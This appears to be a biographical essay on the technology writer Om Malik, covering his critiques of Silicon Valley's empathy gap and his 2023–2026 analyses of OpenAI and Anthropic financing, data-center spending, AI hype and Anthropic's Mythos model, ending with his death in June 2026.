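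Malik's larger example was automation, such as the self-driving trucks that the startup Otto was developing. He thought the makers of such technology paid too little attention to the people whose jobs it destroys, jobs that give them an identity as well as an income. He accepted that these consequences were hard to think about for a founder racing to survive or a chief executive under pressure to satisfy investors with growth. But he wrote that companies as powerful as Facebook, Google, Amazon and Uber could not "wash [their] hands of the impact of [their] algorithms", in a passage he reprinted in *Silicon Valley’s Empathy Vacuum* (2024). He urged his colleagues to visit parts of America where a five-dollar latte was a reminder of inequality. Otherwise, he warned, by 2020 the public would see Silicon Valley as an even bigger villain, much like Wall Street.

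Malik was one of the investors founders had to keep happy, which gives his account of the pressure on them some authority. He could also have done something about that pressure in his own firm's boardrooms, but his advice was mostly for technologists.

Within days, Griffith (2016) replied in Fortune with *Is the Tech Industry Doomed To Be Hated?* She wrote that about three million trucking jobs were at risk, but that progress could not stop and self-driving trucks should also save lives. She noted that Malik had not asked anyone to stop building them. She thought the public resents any concentration of wealth and power, whether in technology or finance. She hoped both sides would show empathy, but thought the richer side had the greater duty to do so.

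Her point about power is a serious problem for the essay, because people who resent the industry's wealth will not resent it much less after an engineer visits. Her point about trucks is weaker, because a company can build the truck and still help the driver. Malik said as much on the radio program Marketplace. *The Valley's Problem with Empathy* (Ryssdal and Bandlamudi, 2016) reports that he proposed listening better, bringing the affected industries along, and retraining some of the people who lose their work. Listening costs little, but retraining truck drivers is expensive, and a company under pressure to grow has little reason to pay for it. SFist proposed hiring more women and people of color, which would at least change who took part in a company's decisions.

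In 2024, Malik wrote that the problem had gotten worse and that fears about AI were adding to it. He had eventually stopped making the argument because people in Silicon Valley saw empathy as weakness. In a comment under the post, he called it "at best" a talking point.

### Two quotations from 2019

One of Malik's early posts about AI, published in 2019, consisted entirely of a quotation from Adam Bly, formerly of Spotify, who said that AI should work the way society wants and needs it to, in line with its laws, ethics and customs. Malik presumably agreed, but he did not explain how society would decide what it wanted or make companies comply.

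He used the same form that October for a warning from Phil Zimmermann, who created the encryption program PGP. In the passage Malik (2019) posted, Zimmermann said that personal computers and the early internet had given power to individuals, but that big data was moving it to the governments and companies that held the data. If Zimmermann was right, Bly's hope was unlikely to be met, because a few companies would have far more say than the public over how AI worked. Malik had raised the same problem himself in 2014, when he asked who was making the rules for the data that phones collect.

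## Writing about the AI boom, 2023–2026

On January 12, 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Malik published "OpenAI Is Not Open", a post of a few sentences. The company was reportedly about to receive $10 billion from Microsoft. Malik recommended a songwriter's critique of OpenAI and called the critique's points "powerful and valid", without adding any of his own.

That November, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Malik wrote that the 24 hours after the firing had exposed the risk of "placing all bets on a single entity", a remark quoted by the software developer and blogger Reece. By 2026 investors were also backing Anthropic, and Malik was asking whether the sums that both companies announced were real.

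### Augmented intelligence

In his January 2024 interview with Stratechery, Malik said he had not been so excited in twenty years. The night before, he had got up at two and spent three hours writing questions in his journal. The period reminded him of 2003, when social software, open-source code and always-on connections were about to combine into a new generation of web companies. This time the technologies were AI chips, faster wireless networks and new devices.

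Malik thought people needed "augmented intelligence", as he preferred to call AI, because they had more data than they could manage. He gave modest examples, such as finding the best of several hundred photographs or removing dust specks from them.

Malik also put his hopes in open source. He recalled that a web company once had to spend $2 million on routers, servers and software licenses, until free software removed much of the cost and let bloggers like him build businesses. Hobbyists were now fitting language models onto watches and tiny computers. He called OpenAI the "pretty young thing of today" and did not think AI had produced a dominant platform yet. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek alarmed American companies in early 2025, Malik took it to show that others could leapfrog the largest companies with clever thinking.

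He was less hopeful about jobs. He thought radiologists, marketing copywriters and call-center workers in India had not absorbed what was coming, and admitted he had no answer beyond his faith in smart people. In early 2026 Jack Dorsey cut about 4,200 jobs at the payments company Block, just over 40% of its staff, and gave AI as the reason. Malik expected AI to destroy jobs but did not take Dorsey's word that it already had. He noted that the stock jumped 22% and thought investors were rewarding the cut, not Dorsey's vision of AI.

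After a conversation in 2024, Malik and the journalist Fred Vogelstein started a newsletter, Crazy Stupid Tech, which gave him a second outlet for long analysis. In a March 2026 piece for it on Nvidia's annual conference, he wrote about an "inference inflection". Malik thought money was moving from building AI models to running them for users, which is called inference, and that this shift would favor companies with paying customers over those that had only made promises.

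### The announcement economy

Malik's posts about AI finance grew out of a January 2026 essay on how information spreads. In a passage quoted in Reece's *Velocity and authenticity* (2026), he argued that speed had replaced authority, so that the network "rewards motion first and judgment later, if ever". On February 2 he applied the idea to business in *openai and the announcement economy* (2026). He argued that when a company announces an enormous number, the number makes headlines and the stock rises, and by then it hardly matters whether the deal closes.

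His main example was Nvidia's September 2025 letter of intent with OpenAI, under which Nvidia might invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of computing equipment. Nvidia's stock rose 4% on the news. Anyone who read the press release closely could have seen that the investment was not a firm commitment, so Malik's criticism applied to reporters and investors as much as to the two companies. Altman dismissed the reports of a rift with Nvidia the same day, writing that he didn't get "where all this insanity is coming from", Bloomberg reported (Gallagher 2026).

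Malik's doubts were borne out within three weeks. The technology analyst Evans (2026) reported on February 22 that Nvidia had replaced the $100 billion plan, which never closed, with a $30 billion investment. OpenAI was also telling investors that it would spend $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030, after earlier announcing $1.4 trillion in commitments with no timeline. Evans noted that the smaller figure was still about $120 billion a year, close to what the largest technology companies were spending.

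OpenAI then announced a $110 billion funding round. Malik first wrote about it using the headline number, then checked the investors' securities filings and corrected himself in *$110 Billion in Name Only* (March 2, 2026).

| Investor | Amount promised | Terms Malik found |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion due March 31; Amazon had to invest the other $35 billion only if OpenAI went public or met a second condition, which the filing concealed |
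| SoftBank | $30 billion | $10 billion each in April, July and October, all from short-term loans |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | No schedule that he could find |

Malik calculated that OpenAI could expect $25 billion by April 1, less than a quarter of the total. When the round closed at $122 billion, Peers made the same distinction in *OpenAI's Fundraising*, describing the money as commitments and "not necessarily cash".

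Malik was right about the schedule, but "in name only" was too strong, because much of the cash arrived. *The OpenAI Bubble*, published in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, put the amount received before SoftBank's October payment was due at $50 billion or more, about 40% of the round. The newsletter is hostile to the AI industry, and a critic of OpenAI had no reason to inflate the figure.

### SoftBank's loans and the data-center boom

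In *The Debt Beneath the Dream* (March 9, 2026), Malik described how SoftBank, the Japanese investment company run by Masayoshi Son, was paying for its stake in OpenAI. SoftBank had promised $64.6 billion in all, for about 13% of OpenAI. It was seeking a loan of up to $40 billion, its largest ever in dollars. Its credit rating was already below investment grade, and the price of insuring its debt was rising. A downgrade would make borrowing more expensive when SoftBank needed to borrow most.

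Malik made two mistakes in the post. He cited reports that OpenAI and its partner Oracle had scrapped an expansion of their Texas data center, but later wrote that the site itself was "being abandoned". He also implied that Son had paid for OpenAI shares by selling an Nvidia stake for $3.3 billion that would since have grown to $150 billion, but Son had sold that stake in 2019. Readers objected that the Nvidia shares SoftBank sold in 2025 had been bought later and had gained little since the sale. Malik added a footnote the next day and told one reader that the sentence "misleads and misrepresents my argument". His argument about debt did not depend on the Nvidia claim. SoftBank had made its first two payments by the summer, though with borrowed money.

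In the same post he compared the data centers to the fiber networks of the late 1990s. The fiber companies had assumed that demand would keep rising and that technology would not change fast enough to matter, and he thought the data-center builders were making the same assumptions. He also cited the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected 30% to 50% of the data-center capacity planned for 2026 not to materialize. The two warnings are in tension, because unbuilt data centers would not add to an oversupply.

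Malik's own rule about networks also counts against the comparison. On April 27 he restated the rule, which he called Om's Axiom: "Give people the pipe and the speeds, and the behavior follows." If this holds for computing as it did for bandwidth, people would use more AI as it became cheaper and more efficient, and the chips would stay in use.

Three days later, in *What I Learned about Hyperscalers' AI Spend* (2026), Malik examined the accounts of four hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centers. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet together planned about $700 billion in capital spending in 2026, nearly double the year before. In the footnotes and in a report by the credit rating agency Moody's, he found obligations not included in that figure. Moody's counted $662 billion in data-center leases that the companies had signed but that had not yet begun. Accounting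 rules let the companies keep these leases off their balance sheets.

He also found that money was circulating between Anthropic and two of its shareholders, Alphabet and Amazon. Both sold Anthropic computing power, so part of what they invested came back as sales. When new investors valued Anthropic more highly, Alphabet and Amazon also recorded the increase in the value of their shares as a gain, though they received no cash. In one quarter Alphabet booked $36.8 billion in gains on its investments, mostly from Anthropic, and Amazon booked $16.8 billion.

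Malik's most useful point was that AI chips lose their value much sooner than fiber does. Fiber stays useful for 20 or 30 years, so Google could still buy it cheaply in 2005, years after the crash. Two-thirds of Microsoft's capital spending that quarter went to assets such as chips, which lose their value in three to five years. If AI companies crashed, the buildings would survive, but a later company like Google would find far fewer bargains among the chips.

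The builders were also richer than the telecom companies had been, as IEEE ComSoc noted in 2025. Malik showed that their spare cash was shrinking. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, had fallen from $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

The biggest difference from the telecom bubble was that the new equipment was in use. In *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox*, Tunguz quoted the chief executives of Alphabet and Amazon, who said after the second quarter that they could not meet demand. Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to the news agency Xinhua. The boom had therefore outlasted Malik's warnings by more than half a year. But Nvidia's revenue depends on its customers' spending, and Lucent's sales also looked healthy until its customers ran out of money.

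### Whether Anthropic's revenue was real

In January 2024 Malik told Stratechery that Nvidia and Microsoft were doing "the same thing" as Lucent, which had lent its customers the money to buy its equipment. The comparison later fit Nvidia better. In August 2026 Thompson wrote that Nvidia was finding new ways for its customers to raise money and spreading the risk of the build-out. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned late that year, IEEE ComSoc asked whether AI companies could pay for their plans if his successor stopped financing them.

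In *More Magic Math from OpenAI?* (March 23, 2026), Malik still used Anthropic as the healthy contrast to OpenAI. OpenAI was offering private equity firms a guaranteed 17.5% return to join a venture that would sell its products to businesses. Malik took this as a sign that OpenAI needed cash, though he allowed that he might be "completely off base". Anthropic, meanwhile, was adding about a billion dollars in revenue every week or so.

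On May 29, in *Anthropic, AI and The “Numbers” Problem* (2026), he doubted that revenue as well. He now called the comparison with Lucent easy and thought people were wrong to focus on circular financing instead of asking, "how real is this revenue?" The two questions are closer than he allowed, since circular deals can produce revenue that isn't real. Later in the post he described such deals himself and said the telecom comparison held in one respect, in that outsiders could not see how the money moved.

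Anthropic reported its revenue as a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. Malik put the figure at about $40 billion and explained why it could mislead. Anthropic's existing customers would bring in $16 billion the following year if they spent only 40% as much, or $52 billion if they spent 130% as much, but an outsider would see the same run rate in both cases. Investors were valuing the company at more than $900 billion, and Malik wanted an S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public.

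Others were already more confident. Two days earlier, the programmer Willison (2026) had argued in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that both companies were selling something customers badly wanted. Evans wrote around the same time that inventing the revenue "would be securities fraud". He gave run rates of $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May.

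Anthropic filed its S-1 in October, four months after Malik's death. It reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, about fourteen times as much as a year earlier, according to Tunguz. If sales rose steadily between Evans's three run rates and then stayed level until the end of June, they would come to about $15 billion. That is close to the reported total, so the run rates had reflected real revenue.

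Some of Malik's narrower questions were still good. He had asked about gross and net revenue, and Evans explained that Anthropic reported sales before subtracting payments to the cloud companies that ran its models, while OpenAI reported them after. The hyperscalers' revenue was also more circular than Anthropic's. Where's Your Ed At estimated that Anthropic accounted for $12 billion of Amazon's $15 billion in annual AI revenue, and OpenAI for $24 billion of Microsoft's $37 billion. The two labs could keep making those payments only if they kept finding customers, or investors willing to cover the shortfall.

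### "Eat Your Words"

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's San Francisco house, and Altman called for calmer language about AI. Malik replied on April 16 with "Eat Your Words". He agreed with Kyle Chayka of The New Yorker that Altman was partly to blame, because Altman had once said that AI would probably end the world but would create great companies first.

Malik thought the AI industry exaggerated because doing so brought in money. As he saw it, fear helped a company raise money to build a more powerful product, which then justified more fear. He accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of worrying in public about models too dangerous to release, then releasing them and raising more money "on the strength of the worry". He wanted companies to describe what AI does and what it changes, which he considered "a big enough story without reaching for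 extinction metaphors".

Malik guessed that without the apocalyptic language, AI would be a very good software product worth "a few billion dollars". Anthropic's sales in the first half of the year were several times that. Fear of extinction does not explain why businesses kept paying for tools that wrote software.

Whether someone profits from a warning also has no bearing on whether it is true. Malik does not appear to have said how likely he thought an AI catastrophe was. He repeated Chayka's two possibilities without choosing between them: either unelected people were leading the world into real danger, or the danger was hype and an economic reckoning would follow. He does not seem to have taken a position on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, or to have backed any particular regulation.

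In August, in a passage that Willison posted, Amodei rejected the general charge. He agreed that the public viewed AI badly but did not think warnings were the main cause. He argued that ordinary people had distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades. Malik had described much the same distrust in his 2016 essay on empathy.

### Belief and evidence at Anthropic

Malik made his harshest case against Anthropic on June 7, in *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026). He began with the name of its most powerful model, Mythos. The ancient Greeks, he wrote, distinguished *logos*, a reasoned claim that others can question, from *mythos*, a story that a community accepts without checking. He believed the name encouraged people to treat the model as a *mythos*. He compared Amodei to the emperor Augustus, who had Virgil's *Aeneid* published against the dying poet's wishes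 because it made his own power look like destiny.

Malik's argument about Amodei's candor was stronger than the one based on a product name. Anthropic had restricted Mythos to a small group of organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, because it considered the model's hacking abilities dangerous. Outsiders therefore had to trust the company about a model they could not use. Amodei had also told *60 Minutes* that no one had elected him to make such decisions. Malik thought that admissions like this made Amodei look like the one honest person in the industry, so people stopped asking for proof. He called this effect "inoculation against scrutiny".

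On this reasoning, Anthropic was at fault whether it hid the dangers, like an ordinary company, or admitted them, which counted as manipulating the public. Malik criticized Amodei in April for releasing dangerous models and in June for holding one back. He also called the company's method "controlled revelation", but the public first learned of Mythos through a leak, as Zvi's *AI #162* reported.

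Some of the evidence he wanted already existed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Claude Mythos Preview, which in April became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. The result came from outside Anthropic and supported the claim about hacking, though it did not show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company. Anthropic also publishes system cards, which are reports on how it tests its models. In the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Readers can question such a judgment, but they depend on Anthropic for most of the data.

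The fullest outside check came after Malik's death. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company always inflates its claims. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore could not check much of the reasoning behind METR's published conclusion, so Malik's complaint remains valid on that point.

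Malik paid $200 a month for Anthropic's Claude and said he loved it. He also corrected people who exaggerated AI's failings. For example, an Nvidia executive said that computing cost his team more than its employees did, and many outlets took this as proof that AI was uneconomic. Malik pointed out that the team did advanced AI research, so its costs were a poor guide to those of other companies.

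### The last weeks

Few of Malik's readers knew how ill he was. John Gruber, who had been chatting with him regularly for weeks, found out only on June 1, when he texted Malik about meeting at Apple's developer conference the following week. Gruber wrote on Daring Fireball (2026) that Malik had been in intensive care at Stanford since mid-April and needed a heart transplant to survive. Malik was therefore in the hospital when he wrote his posts on hyperscaler spending, Anthropic's revenue and Mythos. In the spring he had apologized to subscribers for missing a weekend newsletter, blaming "life and sniffles".

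Malik's last post was titled "Taking a Few Days Off" and ended "Be well" (arun.is, *Good bye, Om Malik*, 2026). He died at Stanford Hospital on June 24, with family and friends around him. The investor Lindzon (2026), a friend for twenty years, had shared Malik's writing with his own readers the weekend before. He wrote that Malik had kept his heart trouble very private. Matt Mullenweg wished on his blog, ma.tt (2026), that Malik had been more open about it earlier, because "you never know what you’ll learn".

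Gruber thought Malik had done some of the best writing and analysis of his career in 2026, and a reader commenting on the family's notice called it the best of his life. The tribute on arun.is praised him for cutting through both "boosterism" and "doomerism". The 2026 posts support the point about boosterism better, because Malik checked funding announcements against securities filings but mostly answered warnings of catastrophe by questioning the motives of the people who gave them.

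Former colleagues wrote more about what he had taught them. One called him a father and mentor to everyone at GigaOm. Another, a technology journalist, remembered his advice on writing: "Don't waste the reader's time."
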